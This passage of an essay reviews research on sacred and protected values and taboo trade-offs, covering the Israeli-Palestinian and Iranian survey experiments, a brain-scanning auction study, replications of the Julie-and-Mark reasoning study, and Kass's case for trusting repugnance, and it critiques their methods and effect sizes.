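- Moral obligation: people regard the rule as binding on everyone, including those who don't accept it.
- Anger at the thought of a trade-off.
- Denial, in which people persuade themselves that no trade-off is necessary.

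According to Lim and Baron, the researchers tested agent relativity by asking people to imagine being offered stock in a company that does something they object to. It is the last share of a special offer, another buyer will take it if they don't, and their decision won't affect the price. Buying the share changes nothing for the company or its victims, so someone who cared only about results would have no objection. People who resist trade-offs tend to think buying it is wrong. Across the five studies in *Protected Values*, each of the properties correlated with resistance to trade-offs.

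People who feel strongly about an issue might agree with every stern statement about it, which would produce such correlations even if they followed no rule. In 1996, Lim and Baron gave students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States a questionnaire about 20 values, and found the same properties in all three countries. They concluded that neither strong feelings nor a wish to impress others explained the results. All the students answered in English, and the Malaysians and Singaporeans came from prestigious universities.

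People who profess insensitivity to quantity do not always maintain it. In later research by Baron and Leshner, people were less likely to insist on a protected value when the violation was small or improbable. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* quotes their description of such values as "strong opinions, weakly held".

Researchers also disagree about what the rules demand. If the rules mainly prohibit actions, people with protected values should prefer to do nothing and let harm happen rather than cause a smaller harm themselves. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* tested this with environmental scenarios and found that people with protected values instead preferred to act and mostly felt obliged to do so. Describing the outcomes positively or negatively also made no difference to their answers, though it changed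 the answers of people with few protected values.

Baron and Spranca's theory explains why someone would refuse to sell a child but doesn't obviously explain the first row of the hospital table. A person who thinks about the price and then declines has not broken a rule against selling children. To explain why others think less of her, the theory would need a second rule against considering the sale, or the assumption that people distrust anyone who had to consider it.

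### Answers on paper

In at least three of Tetlock and colleagues' five experiments, the participants were American undergraduates. In all five, the researchers recorded only what people said they thought, felt or would do. Nobody had to actually end a friendship with Robert or recruit organ donors. The researchers also measured these responses only once, so the results don't show how long the anger lasted.

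Students may have exaggerated their outrage to look virtuous. Tetlock and colleagues reject the idea that the reactions were merely for show. They expect people to express more outrage when others who share their values are watching, but they did not test this.

The ratings also don't show whether participants had reasons for their judgments, which is the question in dumbfounding research. A participant who called Robert's decision immoral never had to explain why, so she could have had a careful argument about hospital budgets or no reason at all.

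*The price of not putting a price on love* (2016) examined a more everyday case, purchases connected with loved ones, and included experienced consumers. People avoided weighing money against love, so they spent more than they would have if they had looked for a cheaper option or asked for a lower price. They were more willing to make trade-offs when the decision involved only money or only love, which suggests that they knew how to compare costs and benefits but avoided doing so when a loved one was involved.

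## Studies of people offered money for a sacred value

Israelis and Palestinians hold land and holy places sacred, and negotiators regularly ask them to give these up. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people in this position react to offers of money for such concessions.

### Three versions of a peace deal

The researchers built their experiments into surveys of 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast these random samples with the self-recruited American students that such research usually relies on.

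Everyone in the experiments opposed the concessions. The researchers counted an issue as sacred to a person who also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify the concession. By this definition, 46% of the settlers held the Land of Israel sacred. Among the students, 54% held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes sacred, and roughly 80% of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

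Each participant then read one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. The first asked the participant's own side for a painful concession in exchange for peace and two states. The second added a material gain. In the third, instead of the material gain, the other side would give up something it held sacred. The researchers designed this sacrifice to bring no practical benefit.

| Participants | Concession by their own side | Added material gain | Symbolic sacrifice by the other side |
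|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Palestinian students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
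| Palestinian refugees | Refugees give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

A second experiment in each group used a different concession, which was to recognise the historic claims of the other side.

Among students and settlers who opposed the concession but did not hold the issue sacred, the added gain reduced anger and support for violence against the deal, as an economist would expect. Among those who did hold it sacred, the same gain increased both. Researchers call this the backfire effect. Refugees who held the right of return sacred reacted the same way.

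The symbolic sacrifice had the opposite effect. It roughly halved the odds that students with sacred values would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that refugees with sacred values would report joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers with sacred values, it cut the odds of intense support for violence to a quarter of what they had been. The evidence is less consistent for violence than for anger, since Ginges and colleagues report no fall in the students' support for violence. Participants also predicted their own group's support for violence rather than reporting their own, which is safer to answer but less direct.

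### Why a better offer could make people angrier

Ginges and colleagues call the backfire effect irrational, because a deal with an extra billion dollars a year is worth more than the same deal without it. That is true only if the money doesn't change the rest of the deal. Suppose a widow's brother-in-law asks her to hand over her late husband's ring to end a family quarrel. If he then offers her $500 too, she learns that he thinks the ring has a price, and she has a new reason to be angry with him. Fiske and Tetlock's theory would predict this reaction, because it holds that people who propose an exchange also propose a view of the relationship. The sacred value protection model would predict it too, since the money makes the forbidden comparison harder to overlook.

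This explanation fits the cash offers better than it fits two of the other deals. In the second experiments with settlers and refugees, the added gain was a life of peace and prosperity, free from attack by the other side. Peace saves lives, and most people hold lives sacred, so this offer should have felt more like a tragic trade-off than a bribe. But it still made settlers with sacred values angrier. Perhaps they didn't believe the promise.

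Disbelief could also have distorted the results for the symbolic sacrifice, in the other direction. If the sacrifice convinced people that the other side was serious about peace, they would have had a practical reason to like the deal more. The researchers checked, and the sacrifices did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed. The settlers' version also offered them little on paper, because the original deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees. People seem to have cared about the acknowledgement itself. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told an interviewer in 2006 that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return.

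More recent polling casts doubt on a blanket rule against material offers. The *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), from the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research and Tel Aviv University, surveyed 1,270 Palestinians and 900 Israelis in July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Khalil Shikaki, who had worked on the 2007 experiments, co-wrote it. A detailed peace package had the support of 34% of Palestinians and 25% of Israeli Jews. Adding a single incentive for their own side raised support to as much as 55% among Palestinians and 60% among Israeli Jews. Palestinian support also rose to 54% when each side was offered an incentive and the Palestinians' was a material one, permission for labourers to work in Israel.

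The two sets of results are compatible. The poll's totals combine people with and without sacred values, so an incentive could win over those without them while infuriating the rest. A question about support would barely detect that anger, because the people who felt it already opposed the package. In another round of the joint poll, Tel Aviv University reported that 56% of the Palestinians who had opposed a package would accept it if Israel released all Palestinian prisoners, and that 43% of the Israeli Jews who had opposed it would accept it if Palestinians recognised Israel as a Jewish state. Evidently, many opponents were objecting to the particular offer. Recognition is a symbolic concession, but the prisoner release is hard to classify, since many families would count a son's freedom as sacred.

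### Iran's nuclear programme

Iran's nuclear programme is a useful test of whether sacred values take a long time to form, as Jerusalem's holiness might suggest, because the dispute over the programme was still fairly new when psychologists studied it. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) describes their first study, an English-language online survey of 75 Iranians. Eight of the 75 said that Iran should not give up its programme however great the benefits. Those eight expected more anger at a deal that included $40 billion for Iran than at the same deal without the money.

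The difference between the two deals was very large (*d* = 4.65), but it came from eight people. Dehghani and colleagues defend the result by arguing that an effect must be large to reach statistical significance in a small sample. That requirement is also the reason for caution, because only a greatly exaggerated effect will pass the test in a sample this small.

In the follow-up, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues questioned 1,997 participants in Farsi, 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes. Another version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third threatened further sanctions if Iran refused.

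Nuclear energy was sacred to 14% of those asked about it, and nuclear weapons to 13%. Among the 193 people who held nuclear energy sacred, those who read about the money or the sanctions approved of the deal less and expected more anger than those who read the basic version. The effect on anger was much smaller than in the pilot, at about 0.4 standard deviations, assuming equal numbers of people read each of the three versions. The effect on approval only just reached significance (p = 0.041), on a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction.

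Dehghani and colleagues present this as the first evidence that threats, like rewards, backfire. But they combined the two conditions after finding no significant difference between them, and with about 65 people reading each version, they could easily have missed one. The study therefore doesn't establish that threats by themselves would backfire.

Their claim that the effect is specific to energy is weaker still. Money and threats made no significant difference to people who held weapons sacred, but the experiment included only 75 such people. When the researchers compared the two experiments directly, the difference in effect was not significant for anger (p = 0.067) or approval (p = 0.55).

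The finding that some Iranians regarded the programme as sacred at all is more secure, and the details suggest why they did. The government had linked the dispute to the struggle to nationalise Iran's oil half a century earlier, and its officials called nuclear technology an "inalienable right". Participants were more inclined to describe nuclear energy than nuclear weapons as a religious duty, a matter of national value and a condition of being treated with respect. Sacred values were also more common inside Iran (15%) than among Iranians abroad (10%), and people who held them tended to be more religious and closer to the regime. A new technology may become sacred quickly when people attach it to an old grievance. However, researchers surveyed participants only once, so the results can't show when people adopted the value or whether official speeches persuaded them.

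These Iranians refused to give up a technology, whereas people absolutely opposed to AI refuse to accept one. The question that identified the Iranians would work equally well for AI, but it has the same weakness in both cases, because respondents can say "no matter how great the benefits" without giving anything up.

### Selling a signature

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) showed participants 62 pairs of opposed statements, from "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are a Coke drinker" to statements about belief in God and about killing an innocent person. Participants first read the statements one at a time, then chose one from each pair. Afterwards they learned that they could sell their choices, so refusing to sell meant giving up money. Anyone who sold "You believe in God" would have to sign a document that said the opposite.

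The sale worked as an auction. For each choice, a participant could name a price between $1 and $100 or decline to sell. She then rolled dice to produce a number from 1 to 100. If the number was higher than her price, she sold and received that number of dollars instead of her asking price. This rule encourages honesty, because asking for more can only reduce the chance of a sale. The researchers treated a value as sacred if its owner declined to sell.

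On average, the 43 participants put 59% of their choices up for sale. One sold every choice for a dollar each, while another offered only 8%. Participants were least willing to sell statements about the sanctity of human life, especially children's lives. The refusals seemed to reflect lasting convictions, since 96% of the unsold choices were the same when participants chose again 6 to 14 months later.

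The sums were smaller than they look, though, because participants received the average across all their items. Selling one more choice for a typical roll of $50 added about 80 cents to the final payment. Many people would refuse to sign a false statement about their religion for 80 cents even if they held nothing sacred. Berns and colleagues reply that few asking prices came near $100, so a higher limit would have made little difference. That may be true of a $200 limit, but asking prices below $100 are a poor guide to what people would do for $100,000.

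### From a brain region to a kind of reasoning

Thirty-two of the participants did the first three parts of the study in a brain scanner, and the analysis used 31 of them. Two regions on the left side of the brain were more active when they read statements they would later refuse to sell than when they read statements they would later sell. One was the temporoparietal junction, behind and above the ear, which earlier studies had found active when people judge right and wrong. The other was the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front, which earlier studies had found active when people retrieve rules from memory. Statements that people would later sell produced more activity in the inferior parietal lobules, which Berns and colleagues associate with weighing costs and benefits. They conclude that people handle sacred values by looking up a rule instead of calculating.

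Neuroscientists call this kind of argument reverse inference. It is only as reliable as the link between the brain region and the mental process, and a region can be active for more than one reason. The temporoparietal junction is active when people think about what others believe, and researchers have long associated the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex with language. Statements about God and killing differ from statements about Pepsi in many ways that could involve either region. Berns and colleagues ruled out several of these differences, including the length of the statements and whether the law covers the subject, but could not rule out all of them.

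The researchers did try to identify the regions independently. In the follow-up survey, participants said whether they had based each choice on right and wrong or on costs and benefits, and the researchers looked for regions whose activity matched the answers. But participants cited right and wrong for 73% of their unsold choices and only 28% of the others. The two comparisons therefore involved largely the same statements, and could be expected to pick out some of the same regions whatever those regions do. The survey answers are also explanations that people gave months later, which Haidt would distrust.

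Other research associates the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum with judging what things are worth. Contrary to the prediction, neither was significantly more active for the choices people were willing to sell. If these regions didn't respond even to goods people would happily price, their lack of response to sacred values is weak evidence that people weren't weighing what those values were worth.

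A later scanning study, *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019), tested 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, who rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Sacred values produced less activity than others in parietal regions, broadly as in the earlier study. They also produced less in the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps the area where Berns and colleagues had found more. The tasks differed, so this isn't a failed replication, but it is a reason not to treat any one region as the mark of a sacred value. A 2026 review, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, notes that researchers had selected the participants for their extremity, which limits what anyone can infer about other people.

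Even a reliable marker of rule-following wouldn't show whether people had reasons for the rule.

### What people say and what they do

Only the auction involved real payments, and its results suggest that people may overstate their refusals. Participants sold their choices more often than they had said they would when the offer was hypothetical. But the two offers were not equivalent, since participants were asked hypothetically whether they would, for example, disavow God for the rest of their lives, while the real offer required only a signature.

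The research also comes from a small group of people. Scott Atran and Jeremy Ginges co-wrote all three main studies and the Iranian pilot, and no independent team is known to have repeated the experiment with settlers and refugees. Their group has continued to study people in wars. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) reports a survey of Gaza after 15 months of fighting, in which about a fifth of the population both held Islamic rule sacred and identified completely with Palestine. These people expressed the greatest willingness to fight, die and make other sacrifices. The researchers also interviewed fighters in Iraq, where they could compare the fighters' answers with casualties and time at the front. This comparison is better evidence of conduct than any questionnaire, but the fighters had already gone to war, and it provides little evidence of how they would respond to an offer of money.

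Dehghani and colleagues point out that Iran expanded its uranium enrichment as sanctions tightened. Sanctions may have hardened Iran's position, but the expansion may equally have provoked the sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The government may never have shared the values of the 14%, or it may have found the bargain tolerable because it could keep the programme.

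## Experiments on what changes a taboo judgement

Offering money to people who hold a value sacred tends to make them more resistant to compromising it. Researchers have also tried arguing with people, addressing their objections, rewording the choice, and asking them to imagine exceptions. Argument has the weakest record, at least when presented as a paragraph on a screen.

### A strong argument and two minutes to think

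In Haidt's model, people can occasionally reason their way out of a first intuition. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested whether people would do this when judging Julie and Mark. Their 142 participants, from a pool of volunteers at Harvard, read the story and then one of two arguments defending the siblings.

The strong argument is that people probably evolved a disgust at incest because, for most of human history, siblings who slept together might conceive a child with a poor chance of survival. Because Julie and Mark used two kinds of contraception, that reason doesn't apply to them, so the disgust can't justify condemning them. The weak argument is that making love is the ultimate expression of love, so more sex between siblings would mean more love in the world, and that brothers and sisters who don't want to make love should at least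 try it once.

The strong argument persuaded participants more than the weak one did when they had time to reflect before giving their verdict, but which argument they read made no difference when they answered immediately. The effect was small (partial η² = 0.04, or roughly 4% of the variation in ratings), but it suggested that people can respond to the quality of an argument about a taboo if they stop to think.

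Sýkora, Herec and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, repeated the experiment with 347 students at Masaryk University in Brno. They registered their prediction in advance and chose a sample size intended to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. The students read Czech translations of the story and arguments on their phones after lectures, with either two minutes to think or no extra time. The table gives their average ratings, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

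| Time to think | After the weak argument | After the strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.52 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 |

The strong argument did better by about 0.15 of a point whether or not students had time to think, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022) later published this experiment with a second one, on 717 students, under the same title as the original paper. In the second experiment the strong argument did significantly better than the weak one, but the effect was very small and no larger among students who had time to reflect. They conclude that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the people tested.

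Sýkora and colleagues favour the second possibility. The Harvard volunteers had judged the siblings much less harshly, so they may have been more liberal and easier to persuade. In Brno, 65% of the students chose one of the two lowest ratings, and only 11% chose a rating on the accepting side of the scale.

The strong argument may also have addressed the wrong objections. It responds to condemnation based on disgust or on the fear that the siblings will have an unhealthy child. But the students whom Royzman and colleagues interviewed mostly worried about emotional harm to the siblings, which the argument doesn't mention. A person with that worry could accept every step of the argument and still condemn the act without any error in reasoning.

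The experiments also had no group that read no argument. A difference in judgements between people who read the strong argument and people who read the weak one could mean that the strong argument persuaded people or that the weak one put them off. People who spend two minutes considering the weak argument's advice that all siblings should try incest may well be put off.

Interviewers can respond to the objections a person raises, yet they have had mixed results with this story. Some people in Limerick came to accept the siblings' behaviour, but none of those who condemned it in Royzman and colleagues' interviews did.

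### Whether reflection makes people more lenient

Paxton, Ungar and Greene's other experiment tried to make people more reflective without giving them an argument. Participants first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer, and then judged moral dilemmas. They gave more utilitarian answers, meaning they more often favoured whatever did the most good overall. But FORRT's page on the 2012 paper lists two further replications, both of which failed. In one of them, taking the test first did not make people's answers more utilitarian.

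People who are reflective by temperament seem to condemn harmless taboo acts less readily. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014) links scores on the same test to how far people treat such acts as moral matters. Political orientation, education, age and gender did not fully explain the link. But this difference between people doesn't show that thinking harder makes anyone more lenient. Reflective people may have grown up among others who discussed such subjects more freely.

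Reflection can also strengthen a person's commitment to a rule. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on experiments in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, but not to consequences. This counts against the assumption that taboos survive only because people never examine them. A person who asks why she objects to something may find a principle and hold to it more firmly.

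### Meeting people's objections

Julie and Mark's story is fixed, so a researcher can only assure people that no harm will follow and hope they believe it. A researcher who asks about a proposed law can change the proposal, as Tetlock did in research he discusses in *Coping with trade-offs* (2000), which the blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* summarises. About 90% of the people he surveyed opposed legal markets in human organs and in adoption. He asked them why, then altered the proposal to address their objections.

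| Main objections | Change to the proposal |
|---|---|
| The rich would get the organs and the babies | The poor receive vouchers for them |
| The poor would sell out of desperation | Everyone has a high guaranteed minimum income |
| There may be other ways to solve the problem | Every method without a market has already failed |

After these changes, 60% were still opposed. A third of the original opponents relented if that figure is a share of all participants, or 40% if it is a share of the original opponents. *Attending to Moral Values*, by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, supports the second reading, at least for organs. Citing a later publication by Tetlock, it reports that 40% of the participants who had held sacred values against the market changed their minds.

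The people who relented had evidently meant at least part of what they said, since they objected to a market that would hurt the poor and dropped the objection when the proposal protected the poor. That counts against the idea that people's stated reasons never contribute to their verdicts. Some may have relented out of politeness, though, because it is hard to keep refusing someone who has just granted everything you asked for.

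The majority who held out are harder to interpret. The blogger, who favours both markets, complains that "There's just no pleasing most people." But some who held out may not have believed the new terms, just as readers don't believe that Julie and Mark will be fine. A voter can reasonably doubt that a government would keep paying a generous minimum income for as long as the organ market lasted. Others may have had another reason they hadn't mentioned, perhaps because the worry about the poor came to mind first and seemed enough. Fiske and Tetlock's theory suggests, for example, that putting a price on a kidney or a child changes how other people see it, however rich the seller is. Only people with neither a doubt nor another reason would be dumbfounded, and the 60% figure doesn't show how many there were.

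People who criticize others' sacred values often hold some themselves. The same blogger calls many popular taboos silly, but says it is wrong to murder innocent people for their organs, even to save many lives, and that no complex talk of trade-offs will change that.

In the version that Iliev and colleagues describe, Tetlock also told people that the sales would be legal only where they saved lives that would otherwise be lost. This answers an objection, but it also weighs the organs against lives, where people had previously seen only money. So the 40% may have relented because the proposal had improved, because they now saw the trade-off differently, or both.

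### Describing the same choice differently

A speaker can make a taboo trade-off look acceptable by describing the ordinary good as sacred too, which makes the trade-off look tragic, or by describing the sacred good as ordinary, which makes it look routine. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, concludes from the research that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when it is redescribed in either way, although the original description outraged them.

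Robert, the hospital administrator, kept the money instead of saving Johnny. If his defenders talked about the patients whom the hospital's new doctors will save, he would seem to be choosing between lives, although his decision would be the same.

Calling a trade-off tragic does not necessarily make it easier. In two experiments, Hanselmann and Tanner found that the difficulty of a choice and the negative emotion it causes follow different patterns across routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs. Someone who refuses a taboo trade-off may find it repellent but easy to decide. If she is persuaded that it is tragic, she has to weigh the options, and she may still refuse.

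Outside the laboratory, a conflict between norms can have the same effect as a speaker's description. Dolan's *Unthinkable and Tragic* (2013) applies the psychology of trade-offs to weapons taboos through the case of General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff during the Second World War. Dolan argues that such a taboo can stop constraining an individual when it conflicts with another norm. A commander who would never consider a forbidden weapon for convenience might consider it if he thought he owed it to his soldiers.

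McGraw and Tetlock tested reframing on smaller offences in four scenario studies published in 2005. Johar reviews these studies critically in *The Price of Friendship*. In one study, participants judged whether John should sell a pen, and a substantial share thought he should not sell it at any price when the offer crossed the boundaries of the relationship. In another, a roommate asked for a favour and offered a market price, an equal favour in return, or a market price in disguise. The open market price confused participants the most, but they were as willing to accept it as to exchange favours. They were more willing to accept the disguised price than either of the other offers.

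The last study concerned a real scandal. President Clinton's administration had let major campaign donors spend a night in the Lincoln Bedroom at the White House, and defended this as friends returning favours to friends. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, describe the defence as effective. But according to Johar, it did not make people who already disliked Clinton less outraged or less keen to punish him. They may have ignored the defence, disbelieved it, or thought it insufficient, and the study can't show which.

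The scenarios may also exaggerate how strictly people follow these norms. Participants learn little about John except his relationship with the buyer, so they have little else to base an answer on. Johar points out that people sell things of sentimental value on eBay all the time.

McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock moved from friends to organisations that people expect to serve a community. They asked 32 students how acceptable nine marketing strategies would be for either a church or a credit union. Rebranding with the help of consultants averaged 5.53 for the credit union and 3.47 for the church, while free child care averaged 5.67 for the credit union and 5.82 for the church. In a follow-up with 53 students, rebranding by a church bothered people much more than child care did (4.21 against 2.21 on a 7-point scale) and made them less willing to join.

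Later experiments in the series tested whether a church or a drug company could reduce objections to a commercial practice by describing it as a service to the community. This worked best when people weren't paying close attention to the organisation's motives or when they needed the product. When people were alert to the attempt to persuade them, the communal justification worked less well and an openly commercial one worked better.

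### Imagining an exception

People can also soften an absolute judgement by imagining exceptions to it. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How serious are expressions of protected values?*, give the example of people who think that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest. The researchers asked people who rejected a trade-off absolutely to imagine a case in which it would be acceptable. According to *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, this effectively reduced absolute answers, which suggests that some of them came from a lack of imagination.

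Participants supplied the exceptions themselves and did not have to believe a researcher's promise about a guaranteed income, so this method depends less on trust than Tetlock's does. It may also change their views less. Someone who says that a forest must never be cut, then thinks of a firebreak that would save a town, has given up the word "never" but can still oppose every logging company that applies for a permit. In ordinary speech, people use "never" for rules that they would break in an emergency, as when a man says he never drives after drinking but would drive his bleeding child to hospital. The experiment shows that researchers can wrongly take this kind of "never" literally in survey answers.

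In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron calls goals "moralistic" when people try to impose them on others regardless of those others' true interests, and argues that protected values are often moralistic. He thinks people often hold such goals together with false beliefs, so various kinds of reflection can weaken them. Tetlock's organ study partly supports him, since some opponents relented once the proposal removed the harm they expected. But their expectation of harm wasn't obviously false, because an unregulated organ market might well exploit the poor.

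### How large the changes are

These effects are hard to compare because some studies report ratings and others report the share of people who changed sides. Where the scales match, the strong argument's effect looks small. Stanley and colleagues' list of possible harms made ratings of the cousins harsher by about three times the difference in ratings between the two arguments in Brno. The list reinforced a view people already leaned towards, which is presumably easier than changing it. It also dealt with harm, which people say they care about, whereas the argument dealt with the evolutionary origin of their disgust.

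Tetlock's revised proposal won over a third or more of the opponents, a large effect for this research. Opponents of organ markets may be easier to persuade than people who condemn incest. It probably also helped that he first asked them what bothered them.

### Informing people or hiding the price

If people change their judgement when a speaker rewords a description, she may have told them something new or kept them from noticing something. One way to tell which is to ask whether they would keep the new judgement after hearing both descriptions.

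The organ market would probably pass this test for some people. The phrase "a market in kidneys" leaves out the patients who will die without a transplant. Someone who changes her mind after hearing about those patients has learned a relevant fact, and she still knows that money will change hands. The roommate's disguised price would probably fail, since it did better than the open price only because people didn't recognise it as a price, or at least didn't have to acknowledge it as one.

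The church and drug company studies also suggest concealment, because communal language was less effective when people thought about the speaker's motives. But suspicion can also make people reject true information. A patient who distrusts a drug company might dismiss an honest statement that its profits pay for research. The benefit for products that people need suggests the communal description works better when it is partly true.

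Seeing more of the options at once is a clearer case of being informed. Bartels (2008) asked people to judge decisions to cause harm. When they judged a decision alone, their approval depended on which moral rules they endorsed and on their style of thinking. When they judged two options together, approval depended on the total harm, and the distinction between doing harm and allowing it no longer mattered. For example, opening a dam might save 20 species of fish downstream but wipe out two others. A person who considers only the opening of the dam sees a forbidden act, but comparing it with leaving the dam closed shows that it would cause two extinctions instead of 20.

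Context can also change people's judgements without giving them relevant information. Iliev and colleagues had two groups read nine dilemmas about harming someone for a greater good. One group began with gruesome versions, in which, for example, fellow hostages scream and plead for their lives, and ended with versions in which the harm would do an especially large amount of good. The other group read them in the reverse order. People became more willing to act in later cases after reading the gruesome versions, and less willing after reading about the large benefits. Neither order gave people a better reason for their answers, so reasons don't explain all of the flexibility in these judgements.

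Politicians have little incentive to explain trade-offs honestly. In another study that the blog post describes, Tetlock sorted students into pro-choice, pro-life and ambivalent groups, then had them judge politicians who took a position on abortion. Some politicians denied any trade-off, some admitted one and were unsure of the right answer, and some set out the conflicting sentiments in detail and made a philosophical case for their own side. The more complex a politician's explanation, the less his own side trusted and respected him, and he won hardly any approval from his opponents. Only the deeply ambivalent students preferred politicians who gave complex explanations.

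### Moral and practical arguments about technology

An argument can also change whether people see an issue as a moral question or a practical one. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) studied this in three experiments with American adults, using messages against two new uses of data: crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Participants read a moral message, a practical one or a control message.

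The moral and practical messages both persuaded people to oppose the technologies, but they had different effects on moralization, the process by which a preference or practical question becomes a matter of right and wrong. People who read the moral message came to see their attitude as more of a moral matter and were less willing to compromise, while those who read the practical message came to see their attitude as less of a moral matter. Exploratory analyses suggested that anger and disgust might drive the increase in moralization, and that a belief that the technology costs too much might drive the decrease.

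People can therefore oppose a technology more strongly while treating it less as a moral question, so the strength of their opposition doesn't reliably indicate whether they regard it as taboo. These experiments don't show whether practical arguments for a technology would soften someone who already rejects it on moral grounds, and the backfire effect is a reason to doubt that they would.

The results give campaigners a reason to match their arguments to their goals. A group that wants to ban hiring algorithms outright may prefer supporters who refuse to compromise, but one that hopes to negotiate an audit rule with employers would do better to discuss the software's cost and failure rate.

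## Arguments on whether an unexplained revulsion deserves trust

Campaigners can sometimes strengthen or weaken a taboo, but whether they should depends on how reliable a guide it is to what is wrong. When someone finds a proposal repugnant and can't say why, her revulsion may still be evidence against it, just as a dog's refusal to enter a shed is evidence that something is in there. That evidence is weaker the more often she recoils from things that turn out to be acceptable.

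Suppose a person recoils from 80% of the wrong proposals she hears about and 20% of the acceptable ones. If she starts out thinking a new proposal is as likely to be wrong as acceptable, recoiling from it should raise her estimate that it is wrong from 50% to 80%. If she instead recoils from 60% of acceptable proposals, the same feeling should raise her estimate only to 57%. Nobody can measure these rates, because people disagree about which proposals are wrong. But much of the philosophical dispute over whether to trust revulsion amounts to a disagreement about these rates.

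### Kass on cloning

In 1997 Ian Wilmut and his colleagues announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. Polls showed overwhelming opposition to cloning people, and many opponents called the idea repulsive without saying what was wrong with it. The bioethicist Leon Kass defended them in a magazine essay that year, then expanded it for a law review. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give an argument adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest, eating human flesh, or even rape and murder, and whether failing to give one would make the horror suspect. He concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence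 of a violation, which stands until someone rebuts it, and that the burden of argument falls entirely on those who would dismiss it.

Kass's examples are all acts that nearly everyone already condemns. They show that people recoil from many wrongs, but not how often people also recoil from innocent acts. Murder and rape support his argument least, because anyone can say what those acts do to the victim. That explanation may sound weak compared with the horror people feel, but it is a complete reason to condemn the acts. Kass also gives no way to recognise a "crucial" case before deciding whether the revulsion is right.

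Kass's own record contains a possible false alarm. In 1972 he argued that new ways of making babies without sex would undermine the support that biological parenthood gives to monogamous marriage. Parents have since conceived millions of children through in vitro fertilisation, and few people now find it repellent. Kass wouldn't accept this as a refutation, because he thinks people have grown used to some things they should have kept rejecting. Fading revulsion looks the same whether people have learned they were wrong or merely stopped noticing. To find out which has happened, someone has to look at how the children and their families have fared.

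Kass gives reasons against cloning, although he doubts that they capture everything. First, he argues that early attempts with humans would be reckless experiments on children, since Wilmut's team transferred 277 nuclei to produce 29 embryos and one live lamb. Second, a cloned child would have the genes of someone who had already lived, and people would always compare the two. Third, choosing those genes would turn procreation into manufacture and give parents a kind of despotic power over the child. The first reason would no longer apply if the technique became safe, and the second is a prediction that could prove wrong. The third depends less on the facts and is probably the closest to what Kass finds repugnant.

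A friend of Kass suggested a good test of whether Kass was simply attached to what is usual. The friend asked whether he would defend asexual reproduction as natural if humans had always reproduced that way and an inventor now proposed sex. Kass replied that human life could never have existed without sexual reproduction, and that only sexual animals seek out others for a purpose beyond their own existence. His reply explains why he values sex, but not how he would have felt about it if he had grown up where humans reproduced asexually.

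### Good reasons that people don't state

A person who can't explain her revulsion may still be right. If the philosopher Daniel Jacobson is right that Julie and Mark broke a sound rule or behaved recklessly, their act was wrong even if interview participants can't say why. A rule-utilitarian, who asks which rules do the most good overall, can support a rule against sex between siblings with no exception for those who are happy afterward. A virtue ethicist can call the pair irresponsible, as some participants did in earlier studies by Royzman and colleagues.

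Kronqvist and Elgabsi (2023), in *Dumbfounded by the Facts*, draw on Jacobson to argue that the sibling incest story sidelines the main objection. Haidt once asked whether sex is acceptable between consenting adults "who happen to be siblings", but many people think it is wrong precisely because they are siblings. Kronqvist and Elgabsi call the participants "conceptually confounded" rather than dumbfounded, because they can't tell whether to judge the event as incest or as consensual sex between adults. In their view, the meaning of words such as "brother" and "sister" already includes how people should treat one another. That may explain the participants' silence, but people can also build a bad evaluation into a concept, as when they understood marriage as a union within one race.

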